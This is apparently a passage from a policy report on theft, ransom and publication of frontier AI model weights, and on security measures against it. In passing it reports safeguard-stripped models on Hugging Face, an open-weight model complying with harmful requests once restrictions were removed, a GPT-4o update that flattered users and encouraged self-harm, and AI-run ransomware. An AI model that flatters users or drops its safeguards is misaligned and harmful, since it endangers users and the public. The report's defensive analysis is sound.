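A victim who pays loses the ransom and still faces some chance of a leak. A victim who refuses keeps the money and faces a different chance. Paying makes sense only while

*ransom  ≤  (chance of a leak if unpaid − chance of a leak if paid) × loss*

Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of a thief's choices, that publication would cost the developer $500 million. The chances below are invented too.

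| The developer's view of the thief | Leak if unpaid | Leak if paid | Most it should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out threats and keeps promises | 60% | 10% | $250 million |
| Carries out threats, often breaks promises | 60% | 40% | $100 million |
| Carries out threats, promises mean nothing | 60% | 60% | Nothing |
| Rarely carries out threats, keeps promises | 20% | 10% | $50 million |
| Comes back for more once someone pays | 20% | 30% | Nothing |

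Whether a developer pays depends as much on what it believes will happen after payment as on its fear of the threat. A victim who pays for a key to locked files can test it immediately, but one who pays for stolen files to be deleted gets only a message from the criminals, and perhaps a video, which can't prove that no other copy exists.

Criminals have often broken this promise. In February 2024 the British National Crime Agency and its partners seized the systems of LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware groups, and found data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. Many lawyers and consultants had advised clients to pay on the assumption that LockBit had a financial interest in keeping its word, according to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) by Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims. Coveware's parent company,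 Veeam, argued in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) that commercial logic would have led LockBit to delete the files. That seems to overstate the incentive, because a group's reputation depends on what victims can see, and nobody could see whether LockBit had kept a copy.

The same month, a group called ALPHV attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical payments. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million. ALPHV's leaders apparently cheated the partner who had carried out the attack by keeping the money, then shut down. The partner still had the data, and in April a second group demanded another payment and posted samples. Vectra AI's *Double extortion ransomware explained* cites the case as evidence that paying doesn't guarantee safety.

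PowerSchool, whose software holds the records of tens of millions of schoolchildren, paid a ransom after a break-in in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed the stolen data being deleted. In May 2025, school districts began receiving demands based on the same data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) describes how MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a group called The Gentlemen in 2026, and the group later added MIP's clients to its leak site to extort them too. Klue, a market intelligence company that stores other businesses' sales information, reportedly paid a group named Icarus in June 2026. Another gang then turned out to have some of the data, apparently because it had broken into Icarus. A Coveware specialist interviewed by ASCII.jp mentioned a victim who had paid eight times.

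Nobody knows how often extortionists leak what they stole after being paid, because only the broken promises get reported. But before paying, a developer would need good evidence that payment lowers the risk of a leak, and an extortionist can't supply it.

Paying for silence could still make sense for model weights, because a stolen model loses its exclusive value within months, while customers' medical records stay sensitive for decades. Suppose an immediate leak would cost the developer $500 million, that this loss falls in a straight line to zero over four months, and that paying would only delay a leak by two months. If the chance of a leak is 60% either way, the developer's expected loss is $300 million if it refuses and $150 million plus the ransom if it pays, so the delay alone would be worth up to $150 million.

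A developer could pay the ransom in weekly instalments that stop if the model appears online. Publication is easy to check, unlike deletion. But the thief could still sell the model privately or use it in secret while collecting the payments.

### How many victims pay?

Estimates of the share of victims who pay differ because researchers count different victims. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that 28% of victims paid in 2025, Help Net Security reported. Ransomnews, cited by DCOD, counted only cases in which the victim's decision became public. The security company Sophos (2026) surveyed organisations whose files had been encrypted.

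| Group counted | Period | Share that paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for all victims | 2025 | 28% | Help Net Security |
| Coveware's cases, all attacks | April–June 2026 | 19% | Veeam |
| Coveware's cases, data theft only | April–June 2026 | 15% | Veeam |
| Victims whose decision became public | January–August 2026 | Just under 9% | DCOD |
| Survey of victims with encrypted files | 2026 report | 48% | Sophos |

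Coveware's payment rate for data theft alone is the most relevant to stolen weights, although Veeam warns that it comes from the firm's own cases, which are not a representative sample. Both of Coveware's payment rates were record lows. They rose slightly in the third quarter, when nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The median payment that quarter was $400,000. Public cases understate how often companies pay, since a company that pays for silence will usually keep quiet about it.

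Victims of data theft have become less willing to pay ransoms. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) tracks how often victims paid the CL0P gang, which repeatedly exploited unknown flaws in business software to steal data from hundreds of organisations at once. About 25% paid after its first such campaign in 2021 and about 20% after another in early 2023. The share fell to about 2.5% later that year, when CL0P hit between 2,000 and 3,000 organisations. Coveware saw no payments after the 2024 campaign. By then, lawyers were telling clients that even if they paid, they would still have to notify people and could still be sued.

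That reasoning applies only partly to weights. A company that loses customers' records has to notify them even if it pays, so much of the damage happens anyway, whereas a developer whose stolen weights are never published avoids most of the commercial damage. Law firms are perhaps a better comparison, because their clients' secrets are valuable only while they stay secret. Silent Ransom Group, which targeted such firms in 2026, collected some very large payments. In October someone leaked the group's internal chats, which named several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret.

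Judging by the figures, a developer would probably refuse to pay, but any ransom it was tempted to pay would be far larger than in an ordinary case. The largest ransom publicly known by 2024 was $75 million, which one company paid to a group called Dark Angels.

### TeamPCP's offers

The Hacker News (2026) links the criminal group TeamPCP to a string of attacks on open-source software packages. In May 2026, a self-spreading program called Mini Shai-Hulud tampered with TanStack, a free set of tools for building websites, and with hundreds of other packages that programmers install automatically. It stole passwords and access keys from their computers. On 11 and 12 May, attackers also published malicious versions of the packages that programmers use to connect to Mistral's models. Mistral removed them after about three hours. The JavaScript versions didn't work, but the Python version stole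 credentials from computers running Linux.

A few days later, a post on a hacker forum under TeamPCP's name offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories, roughly five gigabytes. According to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, the group asked for $25,000, promised to sell to only one buyer and threatened to release everything for free if none appeared within a week. The post included no sample files. Judging by their names, the repositories appeared to include internal tools for training, fine-tuning and running models, as well as work for customers, such as "pfizer-rfp-2025". The price was negotiable, and the group invited Mistral to buy the files itself, which made the sale a ransom demand as well (TechRadar, *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*).

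Mistral gave two accounts. In *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), a security notice last updated on 14 May, the company said an infected developer's device was involved and its global infrastructure was unaffected. It closed the investigation without mentioning the repositories. Apostol, in *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach*, pointed out that the notice did not verify the group's claim. But in a statement to the news site BleepingComputer, which TechRadar quoted, Mistral confirmed that the attackers had got into a code management system. It said the affected data was not part of its core repositories, and the intruders had not compromised its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments.

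The files almost certainly did not include the weights of a major model. The group advertised code and never mentioned weights, which would have been a much better selling point. At five gigabytes, the files were also too small. Even with every weight rounded to four bits, they could hold only about ten billion weights, while the leaked Miqu had 70 billion. A small model could have fitted, but Mistral gives many of its small models away.

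Neither Mistral nor any security firm seems to have confirmed that anyone bought the files or that the group released them when the week ran out. The threat alone is weak evidence of a leak, because the group may have found a buyer, settled privately, lost interest or never had everything it claimed.

TeamPCP made a similar offer for GitHub's own code the same month. An employee had installed a poisoned extension for a popular code editor, and the intruders copied about 3,800 internal repositories. GitHub called that figure "directionally consistent" with its findings in a statement quoted by TechRadar's *GitHub confirms breach*. The group asked for at least $50,000 and wrote, "As always, this is not a ransom." It promised to destroy its copy after selling to one buyer. If nobody bought the code, it would leak it for free because it expected to retire soon. This time it offered samples to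 interested buyers, MyBroadband reported.

On 13 June, more than three weeks after GitHub confirmed the theft, a group using the name Lapsus$ was offering the same code, including the source of GitHub's AI assistant Copilot, to the highest private bidder. Like the first seller, it threatened to release the code for free, this time as a public torrent, according to Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included*. So the first threat had not led to a prompt leak, and the code had evidently reached a second seller. A buyer who had believed the promise of a single sale would have had good reason to worry.

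TeamPCP's talk of retirement also made its promises to leak and to delete less credible, because a group about to quit has no future victims or customers to impress.

### Unpaid thefts of source code

Several companies have refused to pay ransoms for stolen source code, which resembles model weights more closely than customer records do. In June 2021 the game publisher Electronic Arts confirmed that intruders had taken code, including that of *FIFA 21* and the engine behind many of its games. The thieves first tried to sell about 780 gigabytes of material for $28 million, but other criminals had little use for it because they mostly trade in personal and financial data. The thieves then tried to extort the company, which refused to pay. In July they published a small sample and, about two weeks later, nearly everything.

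The Polish studio CD Projekt faced a similar demand in February 2021. Criminals encrypted some of its computers, claimed to have the source code of *Cyberpunk 2077* and *The Witcher 3*, and gave it 48 hours to make contact. The studio had backups, refused to negotiate and published the ransom note itself. The thieves put the code up for auction on a forum with an opening price of $1 million, then announced that they had sold it outside the forum on condition of no further distribution. In June the company reported that its internal data was circulating online. Either the buyer or the thieves broke the agreement, or the thieves had invented the sale to hide that nobody wanted the code.

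In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. It first asked the company to remove a limit that made some graphics cards worse at mining cryptocurrency. It then demanded that Nvidia make its drivers, the software that lets a computer use the cards, open source on Windows, macOS and Linux. Nvidia did not give in, and the group published about 20 gigabytes, including the code for Nvidia's image-sharpening technology. It isn't known to have published the whole terabyte. Criminals soon used stolen Nvidia certificates to make malware look legitimate. Nvidia made part of its Linux driver open source that May, but it had reportedly planned this for a long time.

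A thief with a stolen AI model could likewise demand that the developer publish it officially. The thief could publish it without asking, but only the developer can license it, which would let companies safely build on it. The demand would make sense for a thief who wanted both money and open technology, as Lapsus$ seemed to.

These cases show that thieves sometimes keep a promise to publish, and usually try to make money first. Electronic Arts said the theft had no material effect on its business. Players still bought its games because few people can turn source code into a working online game with its servers and licences. A company or a technically skilled person with enough chips, however, could run a stolen AI model's weights almost at once.

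### How weights differ from customer records

A thief who steals customer records can extort the company, then its clients, then the millions of people named in the files, and can also sell each person's details separately to fraudsters. A stolen model has one owner who loses most from its publication, so the thief has one obvious party to negotiate with. The possible ransom is therefore much larger, but the thief is less likely to get any money at all.

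Records also have a ready criminal market, while weights have few buyers who could use them legally. Those who could use them secretly are mainly governments or companies willing to commit a crime. An ordinary extortionist may not know how to reach such a buyer, and might fear that the buyer is an undercover police officer. The failed attempt to sell data stolen from Electronic Arts suggests that finding a buyer would be hard, and a criminal without one must choose sooner between publishing the weights and giving up.

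Criminals can keep stolen records for years and demand money again, but stolen weights lose most of their value within months. An unpaid extortionist who wants the leak to hurt the victim can't wait long, so a refusal to pay is more likely to lead to a quick leak.

Ransomware that only locks or destroys files doesn't make the victim rely on a promise they can't verify, because they can check whether the files work again. These attacks are becoming easier to automate. In July 2026 researchers identified JadePuffer, believed to be the first ransomware attack run entirely by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A similar program that reached an AI company's servers could encrypt or delete the company's models without copying them out. But a finished model is a small number of files that a developer can back up cheaply, so such an attack would do serious damage only if the backups also failed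 or the model was still in training.

The two threats also conflict, because publishing the model would return it to a developer whose only copy the thief had destroyed.

### Would banning ransom payments help?

Several governments have tried to end extortion by forbidding victims to pay. North Carolina banned payments by its public bodies in 2021, and the British government has proposed a ban for the public sector and operators of essential services. Supporters argue that criminals will stop attacking organisations that cannot pay. Critics answer that a hospital with locked computers may be unable to treat patients without paying, that desperate victims will pay in secret and stop reporting attacks, and that criminals will move to victims the ban doesn't cover. Sophos found that 72% of state and local government bodies with encrypted files had paid, the highest share of any sector.

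The argument about hospitals doesn't apply to pure data theft, because a developer whose weights have been copied can keep running its service. A ban limited to payments for silence would not shut anything down, but it would be hard to enforce. Silent Ransom Group's victims paid secretly, and the public learned of it only because someone leaked the chats.

In the earlier comparison, the criminal expected $15 million from a ransom, $10 million from a sale and $1 million from publishing. If a ban on ransom payments reduced the ransom to zero, a thief who could find a buyer could still expect $10 million. Li and Liao similarly concluded that never paying does not remove the motive when the attacker can sell the data. Without a buyer, the ban would cut the expected return from $15 million to $1 million, which would discourage nearly any theft that costs much to carry out. But a criminal who stole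 the model anyway could then only use it or publish it.

Whether a ban on ransom payments makes a leak more or less likely depends on how many thieves it deters. That number is hard to estimate for frontier models, because nobody is known to have tried to ransom one. Once an extortionist has the weights, a ban can only make it more likely that the thief will sell or publish them.

The developer's decision is also flawed because the payment rule counts only the developer's loss. If publishing the model would also cause $2 billion of harm to other people, for example by helping criminals break into their systems, the limit should be higher for society as a whole. With a 60% chance of a leak if the ransom is unpaid and 10% if it is paid, counting everyone's losses would raise the limit from $250 million to $1.25 billion. The developer might therefore refuse to pay for a delay that everyone else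 would want.

Paying a ransom also harms others, since it funds the gang's next break-in and shows other criminals that stolen models earn money. A government that learned of a ransom demand would have to weigh the damage from this leak against future thefts, probably within a few days and without knowing whether the thief had already given someone else a copy.

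## Why does publication spread a model further than any other theft?

Publication gives the weights to anyone who wants a copy, while a thief who hoards them or a buyer who pays for them wants to keep them from everyone else. A government that identifies the hoarder or buyer can threaten or bargain with them. Once the model is published, paying or persuading the thief can no longer stop it from spreading, and the developer never learns who most of the people with copies are.

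Most people who downloaded a published frontier model could not run it at home, because it needs expensive machines. But they could rent the machines or buy access from somebody who had them, and one skilled group can do the difficult work for everybody else.

### Few holders or many

Like the developer, a state that hoards a stolen model doesn't want anyone else to have the weights. It will keep them on guarded machines and punish any official who sells them. If the developer's government discovers the theft, it can threaten sanctions, offer a concession or warn that it will retaliate for any attack carried out with the model.

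A private sale puts the weights in at least two places, since the seller keeps a copy. Each further sale lowers what the next buyer will pay, so the seller has some reason to limit the number of buyers. But thieves are bad at keeping stolen data to themselves. GitHub's stolen code turned up with a second seller within weeks, and another gang got hold of data that Icarus had taken from Klue. A hoarded or sold model can therefore spread too, but each step takes another leak, theft or sale.

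| | Who holds the weights | Who wants to keep them secret | Who can negotiate | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | One group | The thief | The thief | Ask its government to press the thief |
| Private sale | The seller and a few buyers | The seller and the buyers | Each of them, if anyone can identify them | The same, with less hope of reaching everyone |
| Publication | Anyone who has downloaded them | Nobody but the developer | Nobody on behalf of the other holders | Ask websites to remove copies and sue the people it can name |

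Threats deter people who expect to be identified and have something to lose. Someone who downloads a stolen model along with thousands of other people can reasonably expect not to be singled out. A government can still prosecute the thief, which may discourage the next theft but doesn't recover the weights.

A hostile state with large data centres might do more damage with a secret copy of a model than thousands of hobbyists would with a public one, so more holders do not always mean more harm. But publication gives the model to criminals and to every state that had not stolen it, as well as to hobbyists.

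### What the developer loses

A company that runs a closed model as a service can update its filters, monitor use, cancel accounts or shut the system down. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) draws the dividing line at the moment the weights become public, because the developer can do none of this to copies that other people have downloaded.

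Publishing a stolen model immediately ends the developer's control over who can use it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sorted potential users by what they can do. Ordinary users run what others have prepared, while skilled developers can adapt a model on one machine. Professional teams can retrain it and build systems around it, and the best-resourced groups have skills and computing power comparable to the developer's own. The operator of a hosted service can choose which of these people to admit, but published weights are available to all of them at once. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, so its warnings about openness come partly from a company that publishes open-weight models.

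The developer also stops seeing what people do with the model. In 2024 OpenAI told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American government agency, that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using its models. OpenAI said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. OpenAI had an interest in this argument because it sells closed models, but a developer does receive no records from a model running on somebody else's computer. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* pointed out that the hackers had used closed models even though open ones were available. Open models were much weaker then, so hackers today have less reason to use a service that monitors them.

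Without a developer watching, a user can also keep trying until something works. In September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, Z.AI's open-weight model, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have a 92% chance of at least one success. They are not fully independent, because the model will fail on some flaws every time. Browser makers have usually fixed publicly known flaws, so the people most at risk would be those who had not installed the updates.

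Hosted services miss a lot of misuse too, including much of the copying of Claude's outputs. But Anthropic could detect those copying campaigns, make them more expensive and learn from them, which it couldn't do with a stolen copy of the model.

The developer also loses the power to withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, though one person can account for many downloads. If someone finds a serious fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI can publish a corrected version,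 but nobody has to install it.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Only one person has to do this, because others can then download the altered version. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that in July 2026 more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed. CBS News counted more than 8,000, possibly because it used a different date or search term.

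Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for attacks. The company did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had left similar models online, including others from the same creator. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, argued that an altered model simply answers questions and that people can use it legitimately. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could alter a model themselves but thought distributing altered models to everyone was a different matter.

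Hugging Face would probably act faster on a stolen frontier model, since the developer could claim copyright, but copies would keep spreading elsewhere, as LLaMA's did.

### Why nobody can recall it

Suppose 1,000 people have copied a stolen model, and after a court order or an alarming news story, each of them independently deletes it with probability 0.99. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. On average, ten people would still have the model, and any of them could publish it again.

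| Number of holders | Chance that no copy survives if each deletes with probability 0.99 | The same with probability 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

If 1,000 people hold copies of a stolen model, an even chance of eliminating every copy requires each holder to have no more than about a 1 in 1,400 chance of refusing to delete theirs. People who hurry to download a stolen model are unlikely to be that obedient. Shawn Presser assumed that thousands of people had downloaded LLaMA through his copy alone.

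The calculation assumes that holders decide independently, which isn't quite true. A frightening prosecution might lead many of them to delete the model at once, which would improve the odds that every copy is deleted. But a single archivist or foreign intelligence service that would never delete its copy reduces those odds to zero. The developer also couldn't tell whether it had succeeded, because it couldn't distinguish a hidden copy from a deleted one.

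The thief also loses control of the model. An extortionist who has published it can no longer demand payment for keeping it private. A state that publishes a model cannot offer to take it back in return for lighter sanctions, and a hacktivist who later learns that criminals are using it can't stop them. Before publication, a deal with one person might contain the theft. Afterwards, a plea bargain can still reveal how the thief got in and who helped, but the thief has no control over other people's copies.

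A fast response might limit how many people get the model, but it can also come too late, as Meta's did against the LLaMA download link. At 100 megabits a second, an ordinary home speed, a 500-gigabyte model takes about 11 hours to download, so a developer that noticed within an hour could have the original link taken down before most home users finished. But anyone with a gigabit connection would need only a little over an hour, and a torrent keeps working without the original uploader as long as other people share all the pieces.

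### Holding the file and running the model

Storing a model takes only a disk, but running it at a useful speed usually takes enough fast memory to hold all the weights. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters fill about 1,000 gigabytes at eight bits each, or 500 gigabytes if they are rounded to four bits. The computer also needs memory for the text it is working on.

| Machine | Memory | Share of a 500-gigabyte model it could hold |
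|---|---|---|
| Gaming graphics card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 6% |
| Most expensive MacBook Pro | 128 GB | 26% |
| Mac Studio desktop | 256 GB | 51% |
| Server with eight Nvidia GB300 chips | About 2,300 GB | All of it, with room to spare |

Hackaday's *LLM Moats Quickly Evaporating* (2026) describes a hobbyist's tests of compressed models at home, mainly a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8. Many compressed versions of that model and its predecessor ran on machines with 32 gigabytes of memory or less, and even a one-bit version worked on 16 gigabytes, with mixed results. The trillion-parameter model is 37 times larger. Even rounded to one bit per weight, it would take 125 gigabytes and fill the memory of the most expensive laptop.

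Closed developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, and a frontier model could well be larger than this example. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which covers a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes in a four-bit format. That implies roughly three trillion parameters. Running it takes at least eight GB300 chips, and Mozilla's configuration for serving users lists 64 or more. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but it acknowledged in its report that most people who have a copy of Kimi K3 cannot run it.

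Smaller models lose some ability. In September, the best open-weight model that fitted on a single server scored 52.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, about ten points below the leading model. The best one that fitted on a single chip scored 40, about 23 points below the leading model.

In August 2025, Epoch AI published the latest formal measurement of how long frontier ability takes to reach consumer machines. It found that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real delay might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, is more recent but less rigorous. It reports that between May 2024 and May 2026, the most expensive MacBook Pro stayed at 128 gigabytes of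 memory, while the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. The 2026 model was heavily compressed to fit, and its score may overstate what that version can do.

The models that caught up in these measurements were new and much smaller, so the measurements do not show that a stolen frontier model would run on a home computer within a year. A stolen model stays the same size, except that rounding its numbers makes the file smaller. Someone with a gaming computer would get little directly from the published model, and would probably have a lawful model of similar ability within a year or so. A professional team could shorten that wait by using the stolen model to train a small one and publishing the small one instead.

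### Renting machines, missing parts and the law

People who can't afford a server can rent one. Suppose a machine with eight GB300 chips costs $40 an hour, an invented but plausible figure. A week would cost $6,720, which is within the $10,000 budget that RAND assumed for a single capable professional hacker. A cloud company that rents out a bare machine usually doesn't inspect what the customer runs on it, although it keeps payment records that investigators could ask for.

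Weights are also of little use without a program that can run them. Meta had publicly described LLaMA's design, which helped outsiders get it running within days. The design of a closed frontier model is usually secret, so skilled engineers might need longer to work out how to run it, unless the thief had also taken the developer's code, as the NovelAI hackers did. Once one group had solved this problem, everyone else could download the solution.

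A stolen model would lack the search tools, programming environments and instructions that the developer's service provides, but users of open-weight models already build such tools for themselves. Its users would also lack the training data. That would make the model harder to study and its successor harder to build, but they could still use it. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with a full recipe for the training data.

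Legal doubts would keep banks and large companies from using stolen weights but wouldn't deter criminals. These doubts therefore reduce the commercial damage to the developer more than the danger from misuse.

Tse and colleagues concluded that the misuse risk from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise. That is probably true of who can run and modify them, but it understates how many people can use them. If 100,000 people downloaded a stolen model and one in 1,000 managed to run it, there would be 100 operators, many more than if the thief had hoarded or sold it. If each operator sold access to 500 customers, 50,000 people would be using a model they could not run themselves. A reseller like Jet Night could offer it without worrying that victims would cancel their keys.

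### Does the danger fade?

The stolen copy stays the same while other models improve. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, better methods alone halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months. After two years, a competitor using the same chips could match the stolen model with about an eighth of the computing.

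Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* covers an Epoch AI report that estimated the price of running AI at a fixed level of ability falls about 13-fold each year. Epoch measured the cost of answering difficult multiple-choice science questions, so the figure may not hold for programming or hacking. If it did, a task that cost $100 with the stolen model would cost about $8 a year later with the best alternative, and people who wanted cheap, capable AI would abandon the stolen copy for something newer.

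Some of those alternatives are already good enough for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. A company that needed those tasks done would have little reason to risk using a stolen model.

Meanwhile, more people would become able to run the stolen model. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026. A model that needs a data-centre server in 2026 might run on much cheaper equipment by 2030, though few people would still want it by then.

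Age reduces a stolen model's commercial value much more reliably than its danger. A model that could break into an old hospital system in 2026 can still do so in 2029 unless someone has repaired or replaced the system. But most of the added harm from publishing a stolen model comes in the months before lawful models catch up, when attackers have a capability that many defenders lack.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes that interval as preparation time for defenders, because those with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The Decoder reported that the interval for cyber tasks was six to ten months for most of 2025 and had shrunk to four to seven months by mid-2026.

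Publishing a stolen model can immediately end the time defenders have to prepare. Suppose a power company gets restricted access to a new model, uses it to find flaws in its systems and needs 90 days to fix them. If open-weight models take four months to catch up, the company finishes with about a month to spare. But if a thief publishes the model after 30 days, attackers get the same tool while the company still has 60 days of repairs left.

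### Who else gains?

Published weights also help researchers and defenders. Researchers can check a developer's claims about an open-weight model and study how the model represents information, and some of this work is impossible through an online service. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let outside researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines, which keeps confidential data private and avoids depending on a company that might refuse them. Hugging Face did this when it investigated its own break-in.

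Supporters of openness can also point out that widespread harm has been hard to detect so far. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026, before and after Kimi K3 came out, and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But the interval was short, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and governments. The break-ins at South Korea's largest banks happened in late September and early October.

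Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on the task. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to guard every route and are slower to trust unreliable AI tools in important systems. He cites early polling of experts suggesting that the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term. In the longer term, software defenders have an advantage, because fixing a flaw protects everyone who installs the update. Biological threats are different, because people's immune systems can't be updated in the same way.

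Theft makes the balance of benefit and harm worse for the public, because many of those who could do the most good with a frontier model, such as hospital security teams, university laboratories and software companies, would avoid stolen property. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lawful release would bring benefits worth 100 and harm worth 60. If only a quarter of the law-abiding users were willing to use a stolen copy, the benefits would fall to 25 while the harm stayed at 60. Some researchers would use it anyway, perhaps unknowingly, as those who tested Anything V5 may have done with a descendant of NovelAI's model.

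Publishing a stolen model could still do more good than harm. The model might be only slightly better than the free ones, so criminals would gain little while researchers got a rare look inside a closed system. Or it might be very good at finding software flaws that defenders could fix quickly, while its developer had kept it from almost everyone. Defenders would benefit most in the second case, but so would attackers during the first weeks.

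Developers can help defenders more safely by giving them access to a model without publishing it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview for about 40 companies, and it could widen that group and still exclude obvious attackers. An advocate of openness would reply that this leaves one American company deciding who deserves protection, and that a small hospital or a utility in a country out of favour with Washington may never qualify. That is a good reason to widen access, perhaps with a public body choosing who gets it, but a weak reason to publish, because publication would help attackers as soon as it helped the hospital.

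### A dump and a deliberate release

A developer that publishes its own model can't recall it either, but it can choose when to publish and prepare first. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model's resistance to tampering and its biological expertise. According to Zhang's summary, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on one test of practical laboratory knowledge, and other leading open-weight models performed about as well. OpenAI concluded that publication could add some biological risk, and released the model knowing this.

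Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more users got access through a service, and Z.AI published the weights last. Each stage gave the company a chance to stop and gave defenders some warning of what the model could do.

This preparation did not make the safeguards permanent. By the time of Stokel-Walker's report, altered versions of GLM-5.3 were on Hugging Face, and Anthropic had found that the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once its restrictions were removed. Preparation helps more through measures that users cannot strip out, such as leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and by giving defenders time.

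A stolen closed model would probably start out less safe than a model its developer had prepared for publication. Developers of closed models combine safety training with separate programs that check requests and answers, and with staff who ban abusive accounts. They can accept more dangerous abilities in the model because users can reach it only through these defences. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers set a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for closed ones. A thief who publishes a closed model releases it without the checking programs and the staff, although nobody had judged it safe to use that way.

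The thief might also take an unfinished version, before the developer has completed its safety training. Fireworks described some of the models affected by its October break-in as incomplete. Such a model would come without reliable test results or instructions, and the public would learn what it could do at about the same time as the first people to misuse it.

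## What could stop a dump or limit its damage?

A developer can do far more about a dump before the theft than afterward. It can make the weights harder to steal, or train the model without knowledge that would be dangerous in public hands. Once the weights are online, it can only slow their spread, discourage companies from using them and help likely victims prepare.

Each measure changes a different part of a thief's calculation, and few of them affect all three kinds of thief.

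| Measure | What it changes | State that wants to hurt a rival | Hacktivist or insider | Unpaid extortionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger security | Whether the thief gets the weights | Strong only at the highest levels | Strong | Strong |
| Marks in the weights | The chance of tracing a leaked copy | Little effect | Strong for people who hold a marked copy | Little effect |
| Filtered training data | The harm that users can do | Little effect, since the developer still loses sales | May make publishing easier to justify | Weakens the threat slightly |
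| Removal by hosts, refusal by cloud companies, legal bans | How many people and companies use the model | Reduces the developer's loss | Reduces public access | Weakens the threat |
| Warning and equipping defenders | The harm to other people | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

Retaliation against states and bans on ransom payments also affect thieves' decisions, though a payment ban can push a thief who already has the weights towards publishing them.

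### Keeping the weights in

RAND designed Level 3 of its five security levels to protect against criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading hacking services, each of which can run more than 100 a year. Level 5 should stop most of the few operations that the strongest states treat as top priorities.

From level 3 up, staff can use the weights only through software that answers their requests without handing over the file. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the protected machines. With a limit of ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need at least 100 days to copy a one-terabyte model. That limit still allows about 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary answers a day, at four bytes per token.

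The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about limiting how much data can leave the servers that run a model. Some thought such limits would be extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. The size of the service may explain part of the disagreement. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out about four terabytes of text, so a single limit high enough to allow that traffic would also let a thief take the model within a day. The developer would have to set a separate limit for each small group of machines and make sure a thief couldn't combine their allowances.

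RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If an attacker had a 10% chance of getting through each layer, two layers would leave a 1% chance of success and four would leave 0.01%. Real layers are rarely so independent, because an administrator's stolen account may get an attacker through several at once.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that the next step should be confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted even while the model is running, so that only the chip can read them. A thief who copied the encrypted file without the keys would have nothing usable to publish, sell or ransom. In mid-2024 the technology was not yet ready for a large commercial service.

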